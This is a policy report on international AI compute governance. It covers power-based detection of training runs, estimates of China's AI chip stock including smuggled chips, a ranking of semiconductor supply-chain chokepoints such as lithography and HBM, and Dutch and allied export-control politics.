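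A facility's power use can indicate whether it is running training or inference, without access to the code or the chips. *AI Data Centers Meet Electrical Grids* (2026) describes training, at hourly resolution, as a large and fairly steady load, while inference varies with demand. This difference is only a hint, because an operator could fill the quiet hours with other inference jobs. A faster meter can also detect the rhythm of synchronous training, in which the chips compute together and then exchange results about once a second, making the facility's power draw rise and fall regularly. Inference has no such rhythm, because requests keep joining and leaving the batch.

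In *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power*, Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026) built a detector that follows this rhythm even when it drifts. In simulations, using a meter that took at least two readings a second, it caught at least 96% of training runs that the operator did not try to hide, with a 1% false-alarm rate. They also tried eight ways of hiding a run. Only extreme variation in the amount of work per step evaded the detector, hiding training in up to 73% of five-minute observations. Over a whole day, the detector still caught at least 87% of these runs. In small training experiments, this variation increased the compute needed to reach the same result by 93–267%.

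The power readings in this work came from a model of a data center, not a real one, and other loads with a regular cycle can also set off the detector. Reinforcement learning may be harder to detect than pre-training because so much of it consists of generating text. Scher and Thiergart were more doubtful about power measurements. They expected a government to accept 20% slower training if that made it look like inference. The results of Kimpson and colleagues suggest that disguising training could slow it by much more than 20%, but somebody still has to test this in a working data center.

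### The right count for each restriction

The supplier coalition could put meters and inspectors in its own members' data centers, but not in China's without Chinese consent. Limits on inference are no easier to enforce there. Ansari rated twenty ways to monitor, verify or enforce such limits, fifteen of which build on technology that major providers already use. None of the twenty was adequate against a highly capable state that runs the models itself. A regime can therefore measure how chips are being used inside the coalition, but an assessor has to count chips outside it by what they could be used for.

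| Restriction | What to count outside the coalition | Measure |
|---|---|---|
| Cap near the frontier | All chips that a government or firm could link for one run, including those now doing inference | Arithmetic speed |
| Halt at 10²⁴ FLOP | All AI chips, including those in small clusters | Arithmetic speed |
| Tool-only rule | All chips that can run a capable model, whoever trained it | Memory size and bandwidth |
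| Limits on research | All chips available for experiments or for generating training data | Both arithmetic speed and bandwidth |

Limits on research need a broad count of chips because most of a laboratory's research compute goes to work other than final training runs. A country could stay below any cap on individual training runs and still do thousands of experiments on better training methods. Under a tool-only rule, the number of chips indicates how many forbidden agents an outsider could run at once.

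An assessor could leave out chips that run models but can't train them, if such chips existed. Scher and Thiergart hope that designers will develop some, but they note that not all of today's inference chips are limited enough to exclude. Until that changes, an assessor counting chips for a training cap should include those that a Chinese data center uses to answer customers' questions.

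## Who holds the chips that already exist

No public register lists the world's AI chips, so researchers estimate each country's stock from sales figures, customs records, company statements and satellite images. Their estimates of China's share range from about 5% to 15%, mainly because the researchers counted different things on different dates. The number of chips smuggled into China is the hardest part to estimate.

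### How researchers count chips

Epoch AI estimates the world total from sales by the small number of companies that design most AI chips, using earnings reports, disclosures and analysts' research. But a sale doesn't show where the chip went. Nvidia's immediate customer is often a company that assembles servers, and Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* says chips can take weeks or months after delivery to start running in a data center.

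Epoch AI estimates who owns the chips by dividing the total among buyers, using company disclosures, analysts' estimates and press reports of large orders. For China, it relies partly on the chip's design. It assigns nearly all H20s to Chinese firms because Nvidia designed the H20 to comply with American export rules, and it does the same with Huawei's Ascend chips. If a Singaporean company buys H100s and sends them to China illegally, Epoch AI still counts them under another owner.

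Customs records give a better idea of where chips end up. Epoch AI combines them with figures for domestic production, since they don't cover chips that China makes for its own use. But customs officers mostly record goods by value and broad category, so analysts have to infer how many AI chips were in a shipment.

A fourth method starts with the data centers. Epoch AI compiles a list of large clusters from announcements, press reports and leaks, and rates how certain each one is. The entries can be rough. For the planned Colossus 2 site in Memphis, xAI had announced 550,000 chips of two kinds. The compiler knew only that the first 110,000 would be of one kind, and assumed an even split for the rest.

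Satellite images help where companies publish little. *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap* (Cottier and Bye, 2026) estimates that one of China's largest AI sites, in Inner Mongolia, could supply up to 286 megawatts to AI computing equipment. It puts the site's computing capacity at about 7% of Colossus 2's. Images show buildings but not the chips inside, so such an estimate also depends on knowing what kind of chip the owner has installed and how full the halls are. Huawei's documents helped here because they describe servers designed mainly for large models.

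### Why the shares differ

In October 2026, Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* estimated from customs records that 72% of the AI compute added since 2022 went to the United States and about 10% to China, including Chinese-made chips. The cluster list showed a similar American share in May 2025, about three-quarters, but a higher Chinese share, which Epoch AI put at 15%. The Chinese share is lowest in the ownership data, with Chinese firms owning just over 5% according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners explorer*, published in April 2026.

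The cluster list covers only clusters that researchers know about. The Federal Reserve (2026), which used the list in its charts, treats the Chinese entries as lower bounds because it includes only verified systems and China discloses little. The list also misses chips in other countries, so China's true share was not necessarily above 15%.

The 15% figure is also old, dating from May 2025. Emberson's *Global AI computing capacity is doubling every 7 months* reports that the world's capacity has grown about 3.3-fold a year since 2022. At that rate, it would have grown more than fivefold between May 2025 and October 2026. China could have tripled its stock in those 17 months and still seen its share fall from 15% to about 8%, so a share is of little use without a date.

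Smuggling probably explains most of the gap between the 5% and 10% estimates of China's share. The ownership data leave out smuggled chips, which Epoch AI separately estimates at about 3% of the world's stock. Adding them brings China's share to between 8% and 9%. Customs records may capture some of these chips, because selling them is legal inside China and an importer has less reason to hide them from Chinese officials than from American ones.

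The other members of the supplier coalition seem to add little to the American share. Japan has long been a leader in scientific supercomputing but accounts for little of the cluster list. Much of the remaining 18% in the customs data is harder to assign to either side. In *BIS (Finally) Takes a Stand*, an interview in ChinaTalk, a newsletter on Chinese technology and policy, the former US official Chris McGuire says Singapore, Malaysia, Thailand and Indonesia import far more AI chips than the size of their economies would suggest.

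### Location, ownership, use and legal control

A chip can be assigned to different countries depending on whether it is counted by location, owner, user or legal control. An Nvidia chip in Malaysia may have a Singaporean owner, run models for a Chinese laboratory and fall under American export law. The government where the chip is located can send inspectors, the owner collects the rent, the user improves its models, and whoever has legal control can order the chip switched off.

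To judge how large a forbidden training run could be today, a regime needs to know who uses the chips, because a laboratory can run its work on rented chips as well as its own. It also needs to know where the chips are and who legally controls them, so it can estimate how many would remain after members cut off those within their reach. Members have very little power over a chip in Shanghai, though they can refuse repairs. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* points out that Nvidia would not service large clusters of smuggled chips. Ownership matters least here, although it is the easiest of these facts to find in chip companies' accounts.

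Crawford (2026), in *WHERE ARE THE CHIPS NOW?*, cites a Reuters report that about 600,000 Nvidia H200s were in storage in Hong Kong in November 2026, waiting to go to the mainland. Beijing had let in some H200s but had not approved large-scale imports. An H200 does arithmetic as fast as an H100, so the stockpile amounts to about 600,000 H100-equivalents. A count of chips in use would leave all of it out, but an assessor should include these chips because Beijing could admit them at any time.

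Licenses are an even less reliable way to count chips. The US government approved shipments of nearly 900,000 advanced chips for Chinese companies between December 2025 and May 2026, according to Reuters' *How China got access to Nvidia's AI chips despite rules to stop them*. Approved chips may not have been delivered, and adding the licenses to the Hong Kong stockpile could count the same chips twice.

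### Estimating the smuggled chips

Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) is the most detailed public attempt to count the chips smuggled into China. Each chip has to leave the legal supply chain outside China and then reach a buyer inside the country, so Epoch AI estimated the flow at each end and compared the results. It used a Monte Carlo simulation, which draws a random value for each uncertain input, calculates a total, and repeats this many times to get a range.

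The diversion estimate starts with indictments and press investigations from 2024 and 2025. The alleged cases add up to about 157,000 chips, or 282,000 H100-equivalents. Two cases account for almost nine-tenths of this computing power: $2.5 billion of servers from the American manufacturer Supermicro, and the chips apparently missing from the data centers of Megaspeed, a Singaporean cloud company. Both figures are uncertain. The Supermicro indictment explicitly alleges only that $510 million of servers reached China, although other passages suggest that at least half of the $2.5 billion did. Epoch AI uses a range from half to all of the $2.5 billion.

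The simulation then allows for undetected smuggling, which affects the estimate more than anything else. Epoch AI assumes that investigators have found about a quarter of the flow, partly by analogy with tax evasion, where the detection rate is about 25%, and corporate fraud, where it is 33%. If half of the alleged 282,000 H100-equivalents arrived, and that was a quarter of the true flow, the total is about 560,000. If it was a tenth, the total is 1.4 million, and if it was 80%, the total is less than 180,000. Epoch AI considers detection rates from roughly 10% to 80% and gets a median of 530,000, with a 90% range of 180,000 to 1.6 million.

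The resale estimate multiplies the number of dealers in China by how much each one sells. The Wall Street Journal found more than 70 distributors in 2024, and The New York Times found nearly 100 stores that claimed to sell the chips. Epoch AI assumes that there were 38 to 150 dealers in 2024 and that most sold between 200 and 12,000 chips a year. The middle of those ranges gives around 120,000 chips. Epoch AI then adds chips that buyers obtained without a dealer, which it estimates at about 18% of the total. For both years combined, this method gives a median of 700,000 H100-equivalents and a range of 230,000 to 2.3 million.

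Epoch AI combined the two methods by averaging their simulated totals, with more weight on diversion. This gave a median of 660,000 H100-equivalents by the end of 2025, with a 90% range of 290,000 to 1.6 million. The low end of that range is higher than either method gives alone, which is reasonable only if the methods' errors are independent, so that when one is too low the other usually isn't. The methods rely mostly on different evidence, although five small cases appear in both lists. Epoch AI acknowledges that averaging narrows the range and raises the median, so the 660,000 figure is less reliable than it looks.

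Customs records provide a partial check. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, but Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports to China, according to Juniewicz's *Trade data consistent with $3B of chips smuggled to China via Malaysia*. At the price per unit of computing power in the Supermicro case, the $3.2 billion difference would buy about 180,000 H100-equivalents. Trade figures often disagree for innocent reasons, such as goods passing through a third port, so the gap doesn't prove smuggling. But if most of it is smuggling, this one route accounts for more than a quarter of Epoch AI's median estimate.

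Two earlier estimates are lower. Grunewald and Fist of the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a think tank in Washington, estimated about 140,000 smuggled chips for 2024 alone. ChinaTalk's analyst Aqib Zakaria took over that figure and added a simulation for 2025. In H100-equivalents, with 90% ranges, they compare like this:

| Year | CNAS | ChinaTalk | Epoch AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | 103,000 (13,000–599,000) | 140,000, from the CNAS chip count | 159,000 (64,000–419,000) |
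| 2025 | None | 312,000 (176,000–565,000) | 480,000 (189,000–1.29 million) |
| Total | None | 452,000 (194,000–1.3 million) | 663,000 (294,000–1.59 million) |

The two CNAS-based figures for 2024 differ because Epoch AI allowed for the slower A100s in the CNAS count, while ChinaTalk treated every chip as an H100. For 2024 and 2025 combined, Epoch AI's estimate is about 23% higher than ChinaTalk's in number of chips but 47% higher in H100-equivalents, because Epoch AI assumes that smugglers moved more of Nvidia's newest Blackwell chips in 2025.

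The three estimates are not independent, because ChinaTalk built on the CNAS figure and Epoch AI modeled the resale market much as CNAS had. New cases can also change the results a lot. ChinaTalk's median for 2025 rose from 240,000 to 312,000 after the Supermicro case became public.

Outlook India's *Restricted AI Chips, Third-Country Routes* reports that, in November 2026, The Information alleged that a network linked to Megaspeed had helped move around 240,000 Nvidia chips, mostly H100s and H200s, into China. Reuters could not verify this. If true, it would more than double the 111,000 H100-equivalents in Epoch AI's entry for Megaspeed and make the low end of the range hard to defend.

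### China's stock at the end of 2025

Smuggled chips are only one part of China's stock. In April 2026, ChinaTalk added up every source it could find:

| Source | H100-equivalents | 90% range |
|---|---|---|
| Bought legally from foreign firms | 460,000 | 395,000–570,000 |
| Made by Chinese firms | 904,000 | 560,000–1.1 million |
| Smuggled | 452,000 | 194,000–1.3 million |
| Rented abroad | 1,026,000 | 600,000–1.8 million |
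| Total | 2.8 million | 1.8–4.8 million |

Without the rented chips, the total is about 1.8 million. Epoch AI's figures give a similar total of about 1.9 million, made up of about 1.2 million chips that China bought legally or made itself and 660,000 that were smuggled. The totals agree partly because ChinaTalk took its figures for legal purchases and for Huawei from Epoch AI. ChinaTalk also does not subtract chips that have burned out.

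A reader of ChinaTalk's article pointed to a Chinese government speech that put the country's AI computing power at 1.59 million petaflops at the end of 2025. A petaflop is 10¹⁵ operations a second, which is close to an H100's 16-bit speed. The total would therefore equal about 1.6 million H100s if the officials were counting 16-bit operations, or half that if they were counting 8-bit operations.

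Nick Corvino, in the demand-side half of ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?*, instead estimated how much computing power Chinese companies would need to train and run their models. He also arrived at roughly 2.8 million, and the two authors compared results only after finishing. But his largest category of inference is business use, which he set at about 40% of the American level although companies disclose very little about it. Both estimates are uncertain enough that they could easily have agreed by luck.

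These totals also undervalue the H20s in China's stock. Chinese firms bought about 1.5 million of them, which count as only 224,000 H100-equivalents by arithmetic speed. According to ChinaTalk, an H20 is arguably better than an H100 at serving a model because of its high memory bandwidth. Counting each H20 as one H100 when assessing a tool-only rule would add almost 1.3 million H100-equivalents to the total.

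### The stock in November 2026

By November 2026 these figures were badly out of date. ChinaTalk's *Remote Access Buys Six Months of AI Lead* uses a new model in which rented chips make up about a fifth of China's supply, down from more than a third in April. It estimates that the rented clusters suitable for frontier training total roughly 1.2 million H100-equivalents. If China rents little else, its total supply is about 6 million, of which a little under 5 million are in China.

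The customs data support the same conclusion. At 3.3-fold growth a year, the total sold would rise from 20 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2025 to about 49 million by the end of September 2026, and China's 10% share would be 4.9 million. Still, China's domestic stock would have had to grow by about 3 million in eleven months, more than in all previous years combined. The H200 licenses and the Hong Kong stockpile could explain part of that growth, but probably not most of it.

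The best estimate is therefore that 6 million H100-equivalents are available to Chinese users in November 2026, with a range of 3 to 10 million. The low end assumes that China's domestic stock didn't grow in 2026 and that Chinese companies rent another 1.2 million. The high end is about 1.7 times the best estimate, the same ratio as between the upper bound and the median in ChinaTalk's April count.

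If China put a fifth of its chips into one run for 100 days, as assumed earlier, it could reach about 4 × 10²⁷ FLOP on the best estimate, with a range of 2 × 10²⁷ to 7 × 10²⁷. Even the low end exceeds Aguirre's cap of 10²⁷, so better data on the stock would not make that cap workable for a coalition without China. A year earlier, whether China could exceed the cap depended on smuggled chips. Its 1.2 million legal and domestically made H100-equivalents were enough for a run of 8 × 10²⁶ FLOP, just under the cap, and the median estimate of smuggled chips raised that to 1.3 × 10²⁷.

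China's sites are small by American standards, so the assumption that it could put a fifth of its chips into one run is now the weaker one. Epoch AI listed Colossus 2 at a planned 1.4 million H100-equivalents. The estimate of about 100,000 for Huawei's Horinger site assumes xAI has built that much. At the utilization assumed earlier, which Huawei's chips may not reach, Horinger alone would need more than nine months to do 10²⁷ FLOP. A coalition might therefore count on some delay, but a government willing to wait, or to link three such sites, could still exceed the cap.

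The uncertainty matters for caps between 2 × 10²⁷ and 7 × 10²⁷ FLOP. At 5 × 10²⁷, for example, the coalition is large enough on the best estimate but too small on the high one. The uncertainty makes no difference to a halt at 10²⁴ FLOP, because even the low estimate is about 2,000 times that.

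## Which steps in chip-making can be denied to outsiders

The supplier coalition can't take back the nearly 5 million H100-equivalents already in China, but it may be able to stop Chinese companies from adding many more. It doesn't have to control the whole supply chain to do this. Making a chip can take more than a thousand process steps and as many as 500 specialized chemicals, according to OECD figures in *Artificial Intelligence as an Economic, Environmental, Geopolitical, and Social Transformation* (2026). An outsider needs all of them, so withholding one it can't replace is enough.

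An AI chip consists mainly of a logic die, which is the processor, and stacks of HBM, and a packaging plant joins them together. The scarcest of the three sets a producer's output:

$$\text{chips per year} = \min(\text{chips the logic dies allow},\ \text{chips the HBM allows},\ \text{chips the packaging allows})$$

A company with enough logic dies for a million chips but enough high-bandwidth memory (HBM) for 300,000 can finish only 300,000. If the coalition then withheld logic dies too, output wouldn't fall until the company had too few dies for 300,000 chips. Withholding them is still useful in case the company learns to make its own HBM.

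### From design to server

Engineers design a chip with software that lays out billions of transistors and checks that the circuit will work. Synopsys and Cadence, both American, and Germany's Siemens sell most of this software. Nvidia supplies about 86% of AI chips, according to *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a paper that measures concentration along the supply chain. Design is a weaker chokepoint than that share suggests, because Huawei already designs its own AI chips, and a company can keep using software it has already installed, at least until it needs updates for a newer manufacturing process.

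A factory, or fab, then prints the design onto a silicon wafer in many layers. For each layer, a lithography machine projects a pattern onto a light-sensitive coating. Shorter wavelengths print finer patterns, so the most advanced chips need ASML's EUV machines. The first commercial electronics that depended on these machines came out in 2019 (VerWey 2024, *Tracing the Emergence of Extreme Ultraviolet Lithography*). Zeiss in Germany makes the machines' mirrors. Germany is outside the five-country coalition, but the Dutch government can still block the finished machine.

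The best of the older DUV machines, called immersion machines, put water between the lens and the wafer to sharpen the image. ASML sells most of them, and its only established rival is Nikon of Japan. Fabs can expose the same layer several times to print finer patterns than the machines were designed for, and Chinese fabs do this. Each extra pass takes machine time and adds a chance of error, so a fab gets fewer good chips from each machine. Ball (2025) told Congress that China makes all of its advanced AI chips and HBM with ASML's immersion machines. The Dutch government restricts many of these machines but still allows some models for making older kinds of chip, and Ball said Chinese firms stockpile them or divert them to advanced production.

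Nick Brown, a co-founder of the think tank Center for Technology and Statecraft, estimated in an October 2026 interview, ChinaTalk's *The Lithography Lever*, that China will not make good enough DUV machines in large enough numbers to expand its AI chipmaking much until some time in the 2030s. China has begun to produce immersion machines, but the plan is for only five in 2026 and around 20 in 2027, according to The Standard's *Inclusive governance takes center stage*. China imported about 90 a year in 2024 and 2025.

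Between exposures, other tools deposit thin films of material, etch parts of them away and inspect the result. The largest makers of these tools are Applied Materials, Lam Research and KLA in the United States and Tokyo Electron in Japan. Together with ASML, they sell about 70% of the world's chipmaking equipment. Brown expects China to replace the etching and deposition tools before the lithography tools. *Maintaining the AI Chip Competitive Advantage of the United States*, an older paper from CSET, a research center at Georgetown University, also ranks lithography as the primary chokepoint and these other tools as secondary ones.

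TSMC makes around 90% of the most advanced logic for AI chips, according to Scher and colleagues. Its share of the world's contract chipmaking revenue was 72.5% in the second quarter of 2026, ahead of Samsung with 5.9% and China's SMIC with 5.4%, according to The Tribune's *TSMCs global foundry market share hits record 72.5% in Q2* (2026). That revenue includes chips for cars and household goods, so it understates TSMC's lead in AI. An advanced fab costs more than $10 billion, and a wafer takes months to pass through it, according to *A systematic Approach to constructing a Chance-and-Risk Matrix for Semiconductor Supply Chains* (2026). China can afford the building but lacks the best tools to put inside, so replacing TSMC would take at least as long as replacing ASML.

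Three companies make nearly all HBM: SK Hynix and Samsung in South Korea, and Micron in the United States. *Artificial Intelligence* gives the largest of them about 57% of the market. The paper also reports a concentration index for HBM, the sum of the squares of the suppliers' percentage shares, of 4,174 out of a maximum of 10,000. This implies that the other two companies have about 22% and 21%. China's CXMT has started making HBM3, a generation that the Korean companies began shipping in 2022, according to Hindustan Times' *America’s new chip controls will hit China’s AI industry hard*.

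TSMC also does about 90% of the advanced packaging. Its main process, CoWoS, places the logic die and the HBM side by side on a thin layer of silicon with very dense wiring. *How to Catch a GPU* finds no alternative at comparable scale or yield. The Straits Times' *The chips chokehold that could end the AI investment boom* points out that even chips made in the United States have to go to Taiwan for this step.

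Finally, an assembler mounts the packaged chips on boards with ordinary processors, cooling and network links. Many companies in Taiwan, the United States, China and elsewhere can do this, and an outsider who already had the chips could probably find a new assembler within months. Controlling assembly would therefore do little to deny chips to outsiders, though the coalition could use this step to track where chips go.

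### Ranking the chokepoints

Nuclear export controls work with far less concentrated industries. According to Belfield, each dual-use good on the list of the Nuclear Suppliers Group, the club of nuclear exporters, has between 6 and 59 manufacturers, while many steps in the AI supply chain have one to three. Having few suppliers makes an agreement easier, but how long the agreement would hold outsiders back also depends on how quickly they could replace those suppliers, whether they would have to keep buying from them, and whether members could see who was buying.

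Buyers depend on suppliers more continuously for components than for machines. Every new AI chip needs new high-bandwidth memory (HBM), so a denial takes effect as soon as the buyer's stockpile runs out. A lithography machine keeps working for years after delivery, and its owner needs the supplier only for parts and repairs.

Officials can track chip-making machines much more easily than HBM. Immersion DUV machines cost $60–80 million each, and 90 a year is few enough to follow one by one. By contrast, Samsung alone shipped an estimated 7 million HBM stacks to Chinese customers in December 2024, just before new American controls took effect, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Components Explorer* (2026). At eight stacks per chip, that is enough for almost 900,000 chips. A coalition that announces a denial months ahead may spend its first year or more waiting for such a stockpile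 to run out.

The table ranks the steps mainly by how long China would need to replace them at scale. The times for HBM, packaging and design software are rough guesses.

| Rank | Step | Main suppliers | Replacement time | What buyers keep needing | Visibility of sales |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Lithography | One for EUV, two for immersion DUV | Into the 2030s for DUV, longer for EUV | Parts and repairs | High |
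| 2 | HBM | Three | 3–5 years | New stacks for every chip | Medium |
| 3 | Leading-edge fabrication | One dominant | At least as long as lithography | New wafers for every chip | Medium, since a buyer can use a front company |
| 4 | Advanced packaging | One dominant | 2–5 years | Packaging for every chip | High |
| 5 | Etching, deposition and inspection tools | Four large, many small | Less than lithography | Parts and repairs | Medium |
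| 6 | Design software | Three | A few years | Updates | Low |
| 7 | Server assembly | Many | Months | Little | Low |

Fabrication would take longer to replace than HBM, but it ranks lower because fabrication depends on lithography. SMIC can already make older generations of AI chip with the machines it has, but the lack of EUV keeps it from making the newest. If the coalition lost control of lithography, TSMC's refusal to serve Chinese designers would matter much less.

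HBM may be the more important chokepoint for the next few years, even though lithography matters more over a decade. Brown estimated that even if China used all its existing lithography machines for AI chips, and made or bought everything else it needed, its output through 2035 would be about a tenth of American production. Epoch AI projects that without foreign memory, Huawei's output in 2028 will be roughly 1% of Nvidia's. The two figures measure somewhat different things, but the gap suggests that China will run short of HBM well before it runs short of lithography. The HBM limit will weaken once CXMT can make good HBM in quantity, for which it will need ASML's machines.

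Denying HBM would also do little harm to other industries. In the second half of 2025, the four largest American designers of AI chips took nearly all HBM and 80–85% of TSMC's CoWoS capacity, but only about 11% of leading-edge logic wafers. Most of those wafers went into phones, computers and other products. Banning all sales of leading-edge wafers to China would therefore hurt phone makers too, unless TSMC checked what each design was for.

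Epoch AI expects the shortage of HBM to last through 2027, so for now the Korean companies can sell the memory they withhold from China to other buyers. Some customers have offered to pay for SK Hynix's new production lines. If the coalition stopped building AI data centers, the companies would lose those customers and have much more reason to press for Chinese sales. The control is therefore easier to maintain under a cap on training runs, which lets members keep buying chips, than under a halt on new data centers.

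The ranking could also be wrong about what China needs. *Securing the AGI Laurel*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), calls it a fallacy to assume that China must follow the same path from DUV to EUV, and expects it to look for ways around the chokepoints. Estimates of how long it would take to copy an ASML machine don't account for such workarounds. China could also link more of its weaker chips together, though this would use more power and more silicon.

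A low limit on training makes such workarounds easier. *How to Catch a GPU* argues that a fab able to make frontier AI chips today would be too large and complex to hide. But as the limit falls, less advanced chips are enough to break it, so controlling fabs becomes less effective. A run of 10²⁴ FLOP takes so few chips that an outsider could use several times as many slower ones instead. Barnett would keep the supply chain as narrow as possible by letting chipmaking tools go only to countries likely to accept verification later.

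### New chips and delivered chips

All of these chokepoints restrict new supply, so they change an outsider's share of world computing power without reducing the number of chips it has. If the rival adds nothing and world computing power grows by a factor $g$ each year, the rival's share after $t$ years is:

$$\text{share after } t \text{ years} = \frac{\text{share at the start}}{g^{\,t}}$$

Suppose the world has 50 million H100-equivalents and the rival has 5 million, or 10%. If the world total grows 2.5-fold a year while the rival's stock stays the same, the rival's share falls to 4% after one year and 1.6% after two. At the 3.3-fold annual growth that Emberson found, it would fall to 3% and then 0.9%.

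That decline depends entirely on the coalition's own building. If the coalition stops too, the rival's share stays at 10%, and if the rival can make even a few chips of its own, it rises:

| Case | Rival's share after one year | After two years | Rival's chips after two years |
|---|---|---|---|
| World total grows 2.5-fold a year, rival adds nothing | 4% | 1.6% | 5 million |
| Coalition stops, rival adds nothing | 10% | 10% | 5 million |
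| Coalition stops, rival makes 1 million a year | 11.8% | 13.5% | 7 million |

A rival with 5 million chips can do a run of about 3.5 × 10²⁷ FLOP by using a fifth of them for 100 days, whether its share is 10% or 1.6%.

The coalition is still expanding its chip-making capacity quickly. TSMC spent $40.64 billion on factories and equipment in the first nine months of 2026, according to Market Business News' *TSMC forecasts another sales jump after profit rises 68.7%*. A cap on training runs would allow this expansion to continue, because members could use the new chips for inference. Those chips would also give members a large reserve for training if an outsider broke the cap and the regime collapsed.

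The rival's chips would wear out too slowly to help a halt. If a tenth of the remaining chips failed each year, a stock of 5 million would shrink to about 3 million in five years. It would take about 77 years to shrink to the 1,450 chips that could be left under a halt at 10²⁴ FLOP.

Which product is denied determines how soon the rival's stock of chips stops growing. A ban on finished chips ends imports at once, apart from smuggling. A ban on HBM ends production when stockpiles run out. A ban on new lithography machines is slower, because the installed machines go on making chips. A country that makes a million chips a year and can't add machines will still add 5 million to its stock in five years. *The Lithography Loophole* (2026), from the American Enterprise Institute, a Washington think tank, says China's several hundred DUV machines will almost certainly be able to print millions of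 high-end chips. This is consistent with Brown's estimate of a tenth of American production.

Servicing is the exception, because it lets the coalition affect machines it has already sold. AEI proposes barring suppliers from servicing DUV machines in China. It would also deny new ones to the whole country instead of to named companies, so that a permitted buyer could not pass them on. The MATCH Act, a bill in the US Congress, would also restrict sales and servicing, though allied governments would have to agree. How much output would fall is uncertain, but it seems more likely to decline over several years than to stop suddenly, because Chinese engineers could take parts from some machines to keep others running.

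*Recursive Self-Denial*, a December 2026 paper from Rhodium Group, which researches China's economy, gives an idea of how much these controls might achieve. In its strict-enforcement scenario, the United States stops smuggling and unregulated chip rental and withdraws the licenses for H200 sales. American computing power in 2027 is then 12 times what Chinese firms can use, up from 6 times without these steps. By 2030 it is 17 times as much if China's chipmaking expands slowly and 5 times if it expands quickly. The controls on finished and rented chips matter most at first, but within about three years the outcome depends largely on how well the coalition has restricted the means of making chips.

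Which firms a chip shortage hurts first also depends on existing stocks. Alibaba, Tencent and ByteDance are believed to hold large stockpiles of Nvidia chips, according to the Hindustan Times, while smaller developers such as DeepSeek and Moonshot are much more exposed. A shortage could therefore stop several Chinese laboratories and still leave the country able to carry out a forbidden training run, especially if Beijing ordered the large companies to share their chips.

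### Who depends more on the supply chain

China's economy is 2.7 times as exposed to semiconductor supply shocks as the American economy, according to a study that Daniel Carey of Epoch AI published in October 2026. Carey used input-output tables, which record how much each industry buys from every other, to model a shock to Taiwan's chip supply and a decoupling of the two economies. This method counts indirect dependence on chips. If a carmaker spends 10% of its revenue on electronics, and electronics companies spend 30% of theirs on chips, then chips account for 3% of the carmaker's revenue even if it never buys one directly.

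China assembles many of the world's phones and computers, which probably explains much of the difference. The ratio suggests that China has more to lose from a general breakdown in the chip trade, which gives it some reason to bargain. The ratio is a poor guide to the effects of a narrower ban, because a ban on HBM and lithography machines would still let China buy most of the chips its factories put into phones and cars.

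The coalition is also badly exposed, above all to the loss of Taiwan. The island makes 18% of the world's semiconductors but has 92% of the capacity for the most complex logic chips, according to ITIF (2025), a Washington think tank that relies on a 2023 government working paper. TSMC's Arizona plants have probably lowered Taiwan's share a little since then, but the projects now under way would still leave the United States with only about 10% of world chip output in 2030, according to Jacobs, in *Washington tells Silicon Valley the Taiwan chip risk is no longer theoretical*. ITIF warns that a major disruption could raise American prices for logic chips by 59%, and Jacobs cites a 2022 industry forecast that losing Taiwan's chips would cut American economic output by 11%. Bloomberg Economics (2026) estimates that a war between the United States and China over Taiwan would cost $10.6 trillion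 in its first year, or 9.6% of the world's output.

A blockade of Taiwan would also stop China's share from shrinking, because it would cut off most of the coalition's new AI chips while Chinese fabs kept producing. The supplier coalition therefore has to include Taiwan and be able to keep the island's factories running and its ports open.

China also supplies more than 5% of the equipment and materials that American chipmakers use, and some 90% of the rare earths needed to make semiconductors, according to *New report shows US chip industry's reliance on China* (Ruberry, 2026). AEI's *No Gas, No Chips* (2026) reports that the $1 trillion chip industry depends on a concentrated specialty gas and chemical industry worth only about $5 billion a year. It argues that American self-sufficiency is unrealistic, but that approved second suppliers, mineral reserves and investment in selected plants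 could greatly reduce China's leverage. Chipmakers have to test a new supplier's gas before using it in production, so the coalition would need to start arranging second suppliers well before it cut China off.

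## Whether the supplier countries agree on what to deny

A chokepoint works only if the governments that control it are willing to use it. All five governments agree that China should not have EUV machines. They disagree about older DUV machines and repairs, which China's AI chip production now depends on. The United States also keeps changing its policy on selling finished chips.

### How the controls developed

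The Netherlands has barred ASML from selling EUV machines to China since 2019, according to Hindustan Times' *Not all America's new chip curbs on China are well-advised*. American law could not block the first sale because the machine had too little American content, so the United States turned to persuasion. Secretary of State Mike Pompeo raised the matter with the Dutch prime minister, Mark Rutte, according to *Strip the MATCH Act From the Defense Bill*, an opinion piece by Amuse on X. The Dutch saw an American intelligence assessment, and ASML's export license lapsed. The control has lasted seven years, and ASML still has not shipped an EUV machine to China.

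In October 2022 the United States restricted exports of chipmaking tools and of AI chips from Nvidia's A100 upward, before its allies were ready. The Dutch trade minister, Liesje Schreinemacher, said her government would not copy the American measures "one-to-one", according to the South China Morning Post's *Dutch minister says can’t blindly follow US diktat*. After months of talks, she told parliament in March 2023 that the Netherlands would extend its controls to protect national and international security (Taipei Times, 2023). Japan began requiring licenses for 23 kinds of chipmaking equipment that July, and Dutch rules on the best immersion DUV machines took effect in September. The allies took nine to eleven months to follow the United States, even though they shared many of its concerns.

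Chinese firms kept buying the machines they could still get. Their share of ASML's equipment sales rose from about 15% in 2022 to 40% in 2024. By then the US government wanted the Dutch to stop servicing machines already in China, and was asking Japan and South Korea to tighten controls on tools, according to Fortune (2024). It had also begun to require American licenses for two of ASML's immersion models, the NXT:1970i and NXT:1980i. In September 2024 the Dutch government updated its rules and took over licensing for both.

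### The Netherlands

The Dutch government decides whether to license ASML's exports, since EU law leaves that decision to member states. It prefers to judge sales case by case, according to IO+'s *Dutch reject US MATCH act over ASML export controls* (2026). Prime Minister Rob Jetten defends the existing controls, which his government coordinates with the United States and Japan. In ABC Color's *Jetten abordará con Trump en el G20 restricciones estadounidenses a exportaciones* (2026), he warns that stricter controls would cost ASML revenue, provoke Chinese retaliation and speed up Chinese innovation, which could leave Europe more dependent on China.

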